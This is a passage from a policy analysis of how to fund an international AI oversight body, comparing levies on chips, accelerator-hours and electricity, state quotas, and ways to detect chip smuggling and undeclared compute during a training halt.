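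Sixty-three delegations endorsed the shipping plan in April 2025. That October, two US cabinet secretaries warned that governments backing it could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on ships' crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*. A group led by the US and Saudi Arabia then blocked the plan's adoption. In December 2026 the IMO's members approved a weaker compromise text, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). But they postponed adopting the plan, and talks will continue in 2027, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

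Washington's hostility to international taxes predates the Trump administration. In 1996 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, suggested several such taxes, partly to free the UN from "the daily financial will of the Member States". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Taxation and the United Nations* (2002), Congress responded by barring voluntary contributions to the UN if the UN taxed any American person or company, and it repeated the ban in each yearly foreign-aid budget through fiscal 2002. The wording of such a ban might not cover an oversight body outside the UN, but that body would probably still face the same political opposition.

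The US government dislikes direct payment in large part because it would spare the oversight body a yearly vote in Congress. The government is more likely to consent to a common levy or a quota.

### How a year would run

The EU uses both of these forms. Its members collect customs duties at common rates and forward the money to the EU budget, keeping 25 per cent as payment for collecting it. Since 2021 each member has also owed the EU €0.80 for every kilogram of plastic packaging waste that it doesn't recycle. Spain introduced a tax on plastic packaging, while Germany at first paid from its general budget.

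An oversight levy shouldn't copy the 25 per cent deduction, because parties would have to collect $667 million for the oversight body to receive $500 million.

| Step | Common levy | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Firms file returns with the national tax office | The government reports the computing on its territory at 31 December |
| Assessment | The tax office applies the common rate | The oversight body divides its budget by the reported shares |
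| Collection | The tax office collects from firms | The government uses a levy, other taxes or borrowing |
| Transfer | The government forwards what it has collected each quarter | The government pays a fixed sum each quarter |
| Audit | International auditors compare firms' returns with the chip registry | International auditors compare the national total with the chip registry |
| Correction | The firm pays the difference and the government forwards it | The oversight body adjusts every party's next bill |

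Suppose a party has 1 million of the world's 30 million H100-equivalents. At $16.67 each, it owes $16.7 million under either a common levy or a quota. If a company with 60,000 of the party's H100-equivalents goes bankrupt before it pays, the oversight body loses $1 million under the levy, but under the quota the government still owes the full $16.7 million.

Suppose auditors find another 100,000 H100-equivalents in the same country. Under a common levy, their owner pays $1.67 million and the oversight body has more money than it budgeted for. Under a quota, the country's share rises from 3.33 to 3.65 per cent, which adds $1.6 million to its bill. The other parties' bills fall by the same total, so each party has a reason to want the others' declarations checked.

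A quota also protects commercial secrets better, because firms' tax returns can stay with their national governments. But governments often pay late. UN dues are payable within 30 days of the bill, but only 94 of the 185 members had paid in full by the end of 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service. With quarterly instalments, the oversight body would at least know by April if a government had stopped paying.

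### Getting the money out of the treasury

Under a quota or a common levy, the money passes through a national treasury and can be held up there. The US Constitution forbids the government to take money out of the Treasury without an appropriation, which is a law permitting a particular expense. Congress would therefore have to impose the levy and separately appropriate the proceeds. A treaty that promises payment is not an appropriation, and neither is a tax law that puts the revenue in a reserved account, since that account is still part of the Treasury.

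Most US dues to international organisations come from a single account that Congress funds every year. It received $1.54 billion for fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*. If the oversight body billed countries by the computing on their territory, the US would owe about $360 million, nearly a quarter of that amount.

The timing is also awkward. The US usually pays its dues for a calendar year out of the budget that begins that October. If it did so here, the other parties' $140 million would run out in mid-April, even if they all paid in full on 1 January.

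Congress also limits what it will pay. The U.S. Code bars the State Department from paying more than 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget. The UN sets the US share of peacekeeping costs at 26.15 per cent, according to Better World Campaign's *UN Explained 2025 Budget* (2025), but in recent years Congress has paid no more than 25 per cent. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.59 billion, the gap is about $64 million a year, which the UN records as American debt. Neither limit would bind an oversight body outside the UN, but they show how Congress might react to being asked to pay 72 per cent.

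A permanent appropriation would remove most of these problems. Congress would pass it together with the levy, and it would release the receipts every year without another vote. A 2024 law that appropriated 20 years of aid to three Pacific island states is a partial precedent.

A later Congress could repeal the appropriation, and a president might refuse to spend it. In August 2025 President Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of foreign spending, including dues to international organisations, about a month before the permission to spend it expired. Congress didn't vote on the request in time, and the Supreme Court let the administration withhold most of the money while a lawsuit continued.

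In the EU, the tax is harder to approve than the payment. An EU-wide tax needs the consent of all 27 governments, so any one of them could block it. Each member can still tax its own data centres and pay its dues from its national budget, which is how members already pay the IAEA. If the EU joined the agreement as a single party, its Parliament and governments would have to include the payment in the EU's yearly budget. If the budget is late, EU law allows monthly spending of up to one-twelfth of the previous year's amount, so the delay would not stop the payments except in the first year, when there would be no earlier amount to divide.

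China's Legislation Law requires a statute for any new tax, and its Budget Law forbids spending outside the approved budget. The National People's Congress approves the central budget in March, more than two months into the fiscal year. Until then the government may make legally required payments, which would probably include dues under a ratified treaty. The legislature has never voted down a budget, so a missed payment would almost certainly be a decision by China's leaders. The oversight body might get less warning of it than of an American dispute, which would be public for months.

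### Dividing $500 million among states

The UN General Assembly uses an income-based scale that limits each member's share to between 0.001 and 22 per cent. According to United Nations figures, the shares for 2025 to 2027 are 22 per cent for the US, 20.004 per cent for China, 3.991 per cent for the UK and 3.858 per cent for France. Japan pays 6.93 per cent, and China's share rose by 4.75 points in the latest revision, according to The Japan Times (2024). If the oversight body used this scale, its poorest members would each pay $5,000 a year.

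Billing by computing, chip design or manufacture gives very different results.

| Basis for the shares | Largest payer | Second payer | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | US, $110 million | China, $100 million | $290 million |
| Location of AI computing | US, $360 million | China, $50 million | $90 million |
| Seat of the chip designer | US, at least $480 million | China, up to $20 million | Almost nothing |
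| Place of manufacture | Taiwan, about $450 million | Well below $50 million | The rest |

The location figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing supplied since 2022 went to the US and about 10 per cent to China. The designer figures follow from Epoch's forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing as Nvidia in 2026, and they leave out smaller Chinese designers, which Epoch doesn't track. The manufacture figure uses the UN Scientific Advisory Board's estimate of 90 per cent for TSMC. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that TSMC's US expansion has begun operating, so Taiwan's true share is somewhat lower.

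China's $50 million is the least certain figure. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI computing at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on known computing clusters in May 2025, put 15 per cent in China. China's bill could therefore be between $25 million and $75 million. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because so much of the country's computing is hidden.

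ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 9 per cent of a world total of 30 million. The Chinese figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a location rule would assign to the countries that host them.

The choice of unit matters most for China. It received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of their computing power, because its chips are slower on average, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch's data. A charge per physical chip would raise China's bill to about $90 million.

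### The hold of the largest payer

If the US withheld its contribution, the oversight body would still have $390 million under the UN scale. If contributions were divided by location, it would have $140 million, far less than the $253 million low-cost budget. If they were divided by designer, it would have about $20 million and would have to close.

The danger is greatest when the US stays in the agreement but pays late. Inspectors still have to visit American data centres whether or not the money arrives, and US officials could withhold a payment after an unwelcome report. If the US left, the oversight body would lose most of its income but also most of the sites it inspects.

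This hold is also likely to grow. According to Banyan Hill, the US received 78 per cent of new AI computing in the first half of 2026, compared with between 60 and 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024.

The UN's penalty for non-payment would be too weak. A member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. Under the location rule, the US could run up a debt of $720 million, more than the oversight body's yearly budget, before losing its vote. Suspending a country's vote after two missed quarterly payments would be better, although a country that can close the inspectorate by not paying may not care much about its vote.

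Capping each party's share reduces the largest contributor's hold over the budget but makes the charge on computing uneven. If the US share were capped at 22 per cent, the US would pay $110 million on its 21.6 million H100-equivalents, or about $5 each. Other countries would pay $390 million on their 8.4 million, or about $46 each. Companies would then have a reason to build in the US, which already has most of the world's computing.

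Averaging the UN scale and the location shares is a reasonable compromise. The US would pay $235 million, China $75 million and everyone else $190 million. If the US didn't pay, the oversight body would have $265 million, just above the low-cost budget. Poor countries with no data centres would still pay very little, because their UN shares are small. However, each party's bill would be less directly linked to its chips, and the US would still pay almost half the total.

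### Taiwan

A charge at the factory would make the oversight body depend on Taiwan, whose government may not be able to sign the agreement. Taiwan isn't a UN member and has no share in the UN scale. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and would almost certainly reject a treaty that listed it as a state.

The UN takes money from non-members. Its Committee on Contributions recommended that the Holy See and the State of Palestine pay half of what comparable members would owe. However, both are UN observer states, a status Taiwan lacks.

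The World Trade Organization is a more useful model. Taiwan joined it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", which leaves the question of its statehood open, and China is also a member. The organisation divides its budget by each member's share of world trade, so it already charges governments according to their trade instead of their income. An AI agreement could admit customs territories on similar terms and charge Taiwan only for the chips installed there. TSMC's production records would still be valuable to auditors, and the company could supply them without paying anything.

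### Charging the same chip once

Several governments can have a claim to charge the levy on the same chip. An American company might own the chip, keep it in Finland, and rent it to a Japanese customer. If all three governments charged the levy, the company and its customer would pay it three times between them.

Under the simplest rule, the country where a chip is located collects the fee. If a chip spends 200 days of the year in one country and 165 in another, the first collects $9.13 of the $16.67 fee and the second $7.54. The registry would supply the date of the move.

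A one-time charge on sales needs a credit as well:

charge on arrival = local levy − oversight levy already paid (but not below zero)

If the designer has paid the $27 levy in the US, an importer in Japan owes nothing on the same H100. Unlike Alberta's credit, which counts against income tax, this credit should count only against another party's oversight levy.

Governments that owe quotas have the opposite incentive. Each would rather have a disputed chip count towards another government's total, so the chip could end up in no total at all. The registry should assign every chip to one party until another accepts it. A national levy should also use the same base as the quota. If Japan owed the oversight body for a chip on its territory while the US kept the charge on that chip's sale, Japanese taxpayers would have to cover the difference.

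### Non-parties and retaliation

Most countries could stay outside the agreement without much effect on its finances. If the US and China were the only parties, they would have 82 per cent of the computing, and the yearly fee would rise from about $17 to $20. Under the UN scale, absences raise the remaining members' payments more. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), which the US never ratified, uses an adjusted version of that scale, and Algeria's share there is 0.113 per cent, compared with 0.087 per cent at the UN.

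If the US stayed out, the remaining parties could still raise $500 million by charging about $60 per H100-equivalent. But most of the world's AI computing would be outside the halt, and the US might punish countries that charged its companies.

The US has put pressure on other countries over digital services taxes, which they impose on the local revenue of online companies, many of them American. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, reports that Kenya faces similar pressure and that its 1.5 per cent tax on foreign providers raised only $5 million in 2024. The US has also walked out of negotiations on a UN tax treaty that would address the issue. Other governments could adopt the treaty in 2027.

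A levy on installed chips is easier to defend. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, which an online service may not have. A data centre is a physical presence, and the levy isn't a tax on profits. The levy also charges domestic and foreign owners alike. Still, American companies own so much of the world's computing that they would pay most of the levy in many other countries, and the US government might treat it as a tax aimed at them.

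Resisting US pressure could cost a country far more than the levy raises. A country with 5 per cent of the world's computing would collect $25 million a year. If it exported $20 billion of goods to the US, an extra tariff of 1 per cent would cost up to $200 million. The potential cost of a trade dispute is also a reason not to use border charges to punish non-parties. A party can collect the ordinary levy on imported chips, but a higher charge on a non-party's goods would risk a dispute costing many times the revenue.

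When Trump threatened in November 2026 to tax American companies' data centres abroad, he mentioned Google's planned $15 billion investment at three sites in Finland, according to Information Age. He didn't say whether the tax would also apply to data centres that American companies only lease. That matters in Australia, where an industry group says companies that rent space to others own 87 per cent of capacity. The Associated Press reports that Trump hadn't yet told his officials about the plan.

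The US is unlikely to credit the oversight levy against a tax meant to keep data centres at home, but the levy would be a trivial part of the total. The larger effect would be on how costs are divided, because every million H100-equivalents built in Texas instead of Finland would add nearly $17 million to the American quota and increase the US government's influence over the inspectorate.

### Keeping payers away from inspections

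Five American companies would owe $355 million of a $500 million fee on chip owners. Faivre and Cen list political capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who regulate it, among the limits of taxing AI. Capture would be easier if companies paid the oversight body directly, because a company could delay a payment of tens of millions of dollars while inspectors were writing a report about its data centre. Under a quota, the body would deal only with governments, and its income wouldn't change if a company paid late.

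Companies would still lobby their governments, so the agreement should limit what they can influence. It could require them to pay disputed charges first and claim refunds later, so they couldn't use appeals to put pressure on the budget. It could let them comment publicly on the rules for counting chips but give them no vote on the budget or the choice of sites. Inspectors could also agree not to work for any company that pays the levy until two years after they leave, since the hope of a well-paid job can influence them as much as a threat to the budget.

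The oversight body may find it harder to refuse gifts than to resist pressure. A cloud provider could offer free use of the 5,000 accelerators on which inspectors would rerun companies' work, saving the body $88 million a year. But the inspectors would then be checking that provider's work on machines the provider could take back. The oversight body should therefore pay for its own computing.

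## Evasion, avoidance and cross-checking

Evasion means illegally paying less than the levy requires, as when an owner leaves chips off a return or a trader lies on a customs form. Avoidance is legal, as when a company arranges its business so that it owes less. Tax administrators fight evasion with records, audits and penalties. These do little against avoidance, which breaks no rule, so lawmakers have to change the rules instead.

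US export controls on AI chips have led to both evasion and avoidance. Sending a restricted chip to China without a licence is a crime. Renting the same chip to a Chinese customer in a third country was generally lawful in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US government restricted remote access that November.

### Chips

The best evidence on how chips escape official control comes from smuggling to China. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company, and prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The paperwork listed customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where such hardware can be shipped without a US licence, according to *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

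Prosecutors announced a larger case in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas to fool auditors. Prosecutors still have to prove both cases.

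Asian governments have also acted. Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. On 15 October Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million, which the shipper had declared as electric components. The Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials link the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts.

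Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of it, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. For 2024, CNAS (2025), a US research group, estimated around 140,000 chips, and Epoch's figure is 169,000. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch used part of CNAS's method.

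Customs records provide another check, because a shipment between two countries should appear in the records of both. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since two customs offices may classify the same machine differently. But it is far larger than the total that C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, found by searching individual records. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

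If the chip designer paid the levy on new chips at delivery, diversion would reduce revenue very little, because the designer would have paid before anyone diverted the chip. An exemption for exports would weaken this protection, since declaring a false destination would then save $27 per H100-equivalent. The yearly fee would lose more to diversion. At $25 per H100-equivalent, it would lose $16.5 million a year if 660,000 were missing and $40 million if 1.6 million were. It would recover some of that money if China joined the agreement and the owners declared their chips there. Epoch notes that selling the chips is legal within China.

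Underpricing matters only if the levy is a percentage of the price. If a designer sold a $40,000 chip to its own subsidiary for $20,000, a 0.12 per cent levy would fall from $48 to $24. Tax law usually requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but this rule is hard to apply to chips that a company designs only for its own use, because they have no market price.

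Declared prices can be unreliable even between unrelated traders. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some valuable shipments in the C4ADS data lacked freight and insurance values and had suspiciously round import values. Officials could ignore the declared price if the levy were a fixed sum per H100-equivalent.

### Accelerator-hours

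A company can avoid a charge on accelerator-hours by renting its computing in a non-party. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes how Chinese engineers reportedly carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia in 2025 and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. Malaysia's trade ministry was still verifying the story when Fortune (2025) covered it. The engineers wanted chips they couldn't get at home, which is a much stronger motive than avoiding a levy. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing would save only $2.4 million by moving all of it to a non-party.

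Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on computing can lead companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction. Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt the same rules for cloud providers so that AI work doesn't move to the least strict country. Governments would also need to know who is renting computing power. ChinaTalk argues that the US can't know how China uses computing unless providers have to identify their customers.

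Providers could also escape a levy on rentals by selling finished services instead. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model, so the levy shouldn't copy that definition. A charge on all accelerator-hours avoids the problem.

### Electricity

If the law exempted on-site generation, companies could lawfully avoid the levy by building their own power plants. If the law covered it, they would have to hide a generator to evade the levy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that large-scale covert generation may be possible, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. A government might do this to hide a data centre, but a company would be very unlikely to do it to evade the levy, which would be only about $900,000 a year for a constant load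 of 100 megawatts at $1.03 per megawatt-hour.

Sites that run both AI and ordinary computing are a bigger problem if the levy covers only AI. An operator could overstate how much of its electricity went to ordinary computing, and officials would struggle to prove that the figure was a lie rather than a generous estimate. A charge on all data-centre electricity would prevent this.

### Training runs

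An operator can hide a training run without hiding any equipment, because the same chips in the same building also do permitted work. A developer could also split one run into several that each fall below the threshold. Charging for a developer's total training each quarter would make splitting runs pointless, but the developer could still leave some training out of its report.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system that would provide a second record. Developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check the notice before giving them access to a large cluster. This would work less well when the developer owns the cluster.

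### Which base could lose the most

The table applies these routes to the $500 million reference budget. Only the 3 per cent share for diverted chips comes from data, and the other shares are assumptions about what might happen if the law left the gap open.

| Base | How payers escape | Assumed share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | Hidden or divided runs | 10 of 30 runs | $167 million |
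| Rented accelerator-hours | Rentals become finished services | A quarter of rented hours | $125 million |
| Electricity for AI only | Operators understate AI use | A fifth of AI electricity | $100 million |
| All data-centre electricity | Untaxed on-site generation | 15% of electricity | $75 million |
| Percentage of chip prices | Low prices within a group | A quarter of sales at half price | $63 million |
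| All accelerator-hours | Work moves to non-parties | A tenth of hours | $50 million |
| Yearly fee on chips | Diversion | 3% of chips | $16.5 million |
| Fixed sum on new chips | Diversion after delivery | Any | None |

Different assumptions would change the order in the middle of the table, but training runs would probably stay near the top, because evading the levy on a run saves a lot of money and inspectors have no separate object to count. The fixed levy on new chips is the hardest to evade because a few designers pay it and auditors already check their sales.

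### Checking chips against electricity

Inspectors can use electricity readings to check a declaration of chips, whichever base the levy uses. Suppose a site declares 100,000 H100-equivalents and all of them are H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts their power draw at about 130 megawatts (MW), and cooling brings this to roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

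A busy site may use less than its rated maximum. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif and Newkirk (2024) trained models on a server with eight H100s and measured a peak of 8.4 kilowatts, 18 per cent below the manufacturer's rating, even though the chips were almost fully in use. At that level the whole site would draw about 115 MW. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded power use closer to the maximum in a demanding numerical test, at about 695 watts per H100 compared with the chip's limit of 700 watts.

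A reading of 70 MW would show that 100,000 H100s weren't all working at full load, but not why. Many could be idle. Assuming an idle chip and its share of the server and cooling use 0.35 kilowatts, the site would draw 70 MW with a third of its chips busy.

The operator might also have newer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Chips one year newer than the H100 could therefore supply 100,000 H100-equivalents on about 88 MW, or 72 MW if they also ran 18 per cent below their rated power. A site metered at 70 MW could then be almost fully busy, so the declaration needs to list chip models as well as the total.

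The most worrying explanation is that some of the chips are somewhere else. Replicas like those in the American smuggling case might pass a visual count, but they would use no power. Inspectors could ask the operator to run every declared chip at full load for an hour. If a site full of H100s still drew only 70 MW, many of the chips would be missing or broken.

A reading of 250 MW would mean that something other than the declared chips was using about 110 MW. That is enough to run roughly 79,000 more H100s, which would owe almost $2 million a year under the installed-chip fee. Ordinary servers in the same building could also be using the power. Inefficient cooling is less likely, because cooling and other overheads would have to use about 120 MW, nearly as much as the servers.

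Scher and colleagues would follow up unusually high power use with an inspection. This seems right, since a high power reading alone wouldn't justify a penalty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests other evidence, including security cameras and suppliers' records of specialised components. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, a method the IAEA uses at nuclear sites.

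The power check would miss smaller discrepancies. A site with 120,000 H100s running at the level Latif and Newkirk measured would draw about 138 MW, which is consistent with a declaration of 100,000 H100s running at full load. Even if the power draw matched the declaration exactly, it wouldn't show that the operator was obeying the halt. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that power meters can't show what the chips are computing, and a forbidden training run might use as much electricity as a day of customers' queries.

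### Why a small levy is a weak motive to cheat

Evasion doesn't pay if:

chance of detection × penalty > sum saved

Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of chip diversion is detected, with a median of 25 per cent, partly based on evidence about tax evasion. To deter evasion of the levy, the total penalty, including the unpaid levy, must be more than four times the sum saved if the detection rate is 25 per cent, and more than ten times if it is 10 per cent.

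| What the company hides | Sum saved | Penalty needed at 25% | Penalty needed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of 216 H100s | $5,800 | $23,000 | $58,000 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents for a year | $25,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| A tenth of the hours at a site with 100,000 | $250,000 | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| A training run of 10^26 FLOP, charged per FLOP | $17 million | $68 million | $170 million |

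The first row is based on an order for 27 H100 servers in the California case, priced at about $7.6 million, and assumes eight chips per server. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler could make $3.8 million to $7.6 million on the order before expenses, at least 650 times the $5,800 levy. The defendant in that case faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted. Someone willing to take that risk for millions of dollars would do so with or without the levy.

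The same is true of a developer trying to escape the halt. Under a charge on all accelerator-hours, hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP saves about $340,000. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of just under $1.4 million would remove the tax motive. But if the developer expected the model to earn $140 million more than it cost, the penalty would have to exceed $560 million, and a government that wanted the model for its army might ignore a fine of any size.

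Tax penalties can therefore stay modest, provided the agreement has much stronger sanctions for breaking the halt. A charge per FLOP would need larger penalties, because hiding a single run would save so much tax.

### Charging for what inspectors need to know

Using one declaration for both the levy and inspections has two advantages. Faivre and Cen point out that tax systems already have independent public auditing, which many newer kinds of regulation lack. A false return can also be easier to prove than a forbidden training run, because a prosecutor would have to show that the owner had a chip and knowingly left it off the return, but not what the chip had computed.

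The disadvantage is that owners pay more when they declare more. This matters most when the agreement begins. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect most existing computing capacity to come under control through declarations at that point. Inspectors can track new chips from the few factories that make them, but they would have to search for existing chips that owners did not declare. Satellites reliably find only sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

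Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.1 million attributed to China and many that belong to smaller or unknown owners. If these figures count H100-equivalents, an immediate annual fee of $25 per H100-equivalent would cost the owners of those 4.5 million up to $112 million a year in total if they came forward.

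A low rate reduces this problem and makes an omission more informative. At $25 per chip, an owner who hides 1,000 chips takes a large risk to save only $25,000, so inspectors would have good reason to suspect something worse than tax evasion. At $2,500 per chip, the owner would save $2.5 million, and many more of the suspects would be ordinary tax evaders.

Three changes to the system could weaken the incentive further. The first is to separate the filings. Operators would declare their chips to the oversight body and file a tax return with their government, and the law would bar the tax office from using the declaration. Inspectors could still read the tax returns. But companies would have to trust that a government short of money wouldn't change the law. Separate filings also wouldn't help under a quota, where the oversight body uses the registry to calculate each country's bill, so the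 government gains if its companies under-declare.

With a flat fee per site, a company would save nothing by hiding chips inside a declared data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, so each would pay about $1 million a year to raise $500 million. Satellites could find most of these sites even if their owners didn't declare them. But small sites would pay far more per chip than large ones. Some of the 500 may also do little AI work, and a company could avoid the fee by staying just below 10 MW.

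The best option is to make the first registration free. If the levy applies only to new chips, this costs nothing, because owners of older chips owe nothing anyway. With a yearly fee of $25, a free first year for the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost the whole $500 million, which governments would have to provide until the fee began.

Free registration should have a deadline. If inspectors found 1,000 unregistered H100-equivalents three years later, the owner could owe $75,000 in fees and a $750,000 penalty. Before the deadline, governments should promise not to use a registration to prosecute someone for buying smuggled chips. The US government may resist such an amnesty, but without it the owners of those chips would have a strong reason to hide them.

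## Keeping the oversight body funded when a halt shrinks the industry

A halt could cut off the money that pays for its own enforcement. The levy is too small to shrink the industry much, but the agreement it funds could. Inspectors would still have to visit the same buildings, including those where operators had switched off the chips.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is detailed enough to trace the effect on each base.

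### What the agreement would restrict

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the higher limit. Developers could still do smaller runs, with approval required above 10^22 FLOP, but a levy on these would raise very little. At the earlier rate of $167,000 per 10^24 FLOP, raising $500 million a year would take about 3,000 runs at the 10^24 limit.

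Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. This restriction could reduce demand for computing more than the cap on training runs would. Epoch AI finds that final training runs are a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. In 2024, OpenAI spent most of the rest on experiments.

Under the agreement, chipmakers could keep selling to customers in participating states, because those sales would normally be approved, but several provisions would reduce total sales. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if the oversight body couldn't track their output. The Executive Council, initially the US and China, could limit yearly production to replacing old chips and "modest expansion". Sales to non-parties would normally be refused. A ban on designing faster or more efficient AI chips would also give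 owners less reason to replace the ones they have.

| Provision | New chips | Hours and electricity | Installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training and research | Lower demand | Fall unless other work fills the gap | No direct effect |
| Limits on production | Large fall | Slow fall as chips wear out | Slow fall as chips wear out |
| Order to switch chips off | Lower demand | Fall at once | No direct effect |

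The agreement would make the installed-chip fee easier to collect. Parties would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Broken and retired chips would stay on it until the oversight body certified their destruction.

The oversight body's costs would probably stay level or rise during a halt. Inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in person. Scher and colleagues also want interviews with AI researchers, which the reference budget leaves out. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing each of them once a year, at an assumed $5,000 per interview, would add $25 million a year. Moving small clusters into fewer buildings would save some inspection visits.

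A shortage of money could also change what the agreement permits. In the earlier treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, a medium-sized training run counts as approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, although the agency can ask for more time. An understaffed agency might therefore approve runs by default. Scher and colleagues require written approval, so a shortage of inspectors would delay permitted work.

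Operators must switch off chips the body can't verify, so losing inspectors could mean fewer chips running. Under a charge on accelerator-hours, that would reduce the next year's revenue and could force the body to cut more inspectors. Companies would have a strong reason to prevent this, since a chip rented at $2 an hour for 60 per cent of the year earns about $10,500, far more than any version of the levy would cost.

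### A scenario for the first year

The scenario below starts from the $500 million reference budget and keeps every rate unchanged. Its percentages are assumptions chosen to test the levy, and the agreement doesn't prescribe them.

| Base | Assumed fall | Revenue | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 90% | $50 million | $450 million |
| Accelerator-hours | 30% | $350 million | $150 million |
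| Electricity | 25% | $375 million | $125 million |
| Training runs above the cap | 100% | Zero | $500 million |

The shortfall could be larger if the oversight body opened in the same year as the halt. Equipping 80 large sites at once costs $192 million more than the reference budget allows for a normal year. The body would then need $692 million, but it would receive $50 million if the levy were a charge on new chips.

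Revenue from the installed-chip fee would fall slowly at first and faster later, because most of the world's AI chips are new. Suppose the halt begins with 30 million H100-equivalents installed, the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year, and every chip leaves the register after five years. Fewer than 1 million would leave in the first year, but more than 18 million would leave in the fifth. The table shows the yearly revenue in millions of dollars, with the fee at $16.67 and the sales charge at $27.

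| Year of the halt | Sales charge, if owners only replace old chips | Fee, if owners replace old chips | Fee, if sales stay 90% down | Fee, if nobody makes new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 500 | 520 | 489 |
| 2 | 28 | 500 | 533 | 472 |
| 3 | 74 | 500 | 519 | 426 |
| 4 | 192 | 500 | 431 | 308 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 154 | 0 |

The fee would therefore fund the body for about three years under any of these assumptions, but revenue could then fall quickly. In practice the drop would be more gradual, because owners who couldn't buy better chips would probably run their old ones for longer, and owners would still owe the fee on broken chips until someone destroyed them.

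### How realistic the percentages are

The table supports a 90 per cent fall in chip sales, at least at first. If the Executive Council allowed only replacements, few chips would initially be old enough, so sales would drop by about 96 per cent in the first year and 94 per cent in the second before recovering.

Ordinary slumps are much milder. Worldwide semiconductor sales fell by about a third in 2001, when the dot-com boom ended. After a fall of that size, a charge on new chips would still raise about $333 million. A halt could do more damage because so many buyers are paying for future growth. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Such companies need savings or outside finance to keep buying, and lenders could withdraw before any limit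 on production took effect.

How far a halt would reduce accelerator-hours depends on how much computing now goes to training and research. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for research and development, including training, and half for inference, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, or about 60 per cent of the total, and about $2.7 billion on inference.

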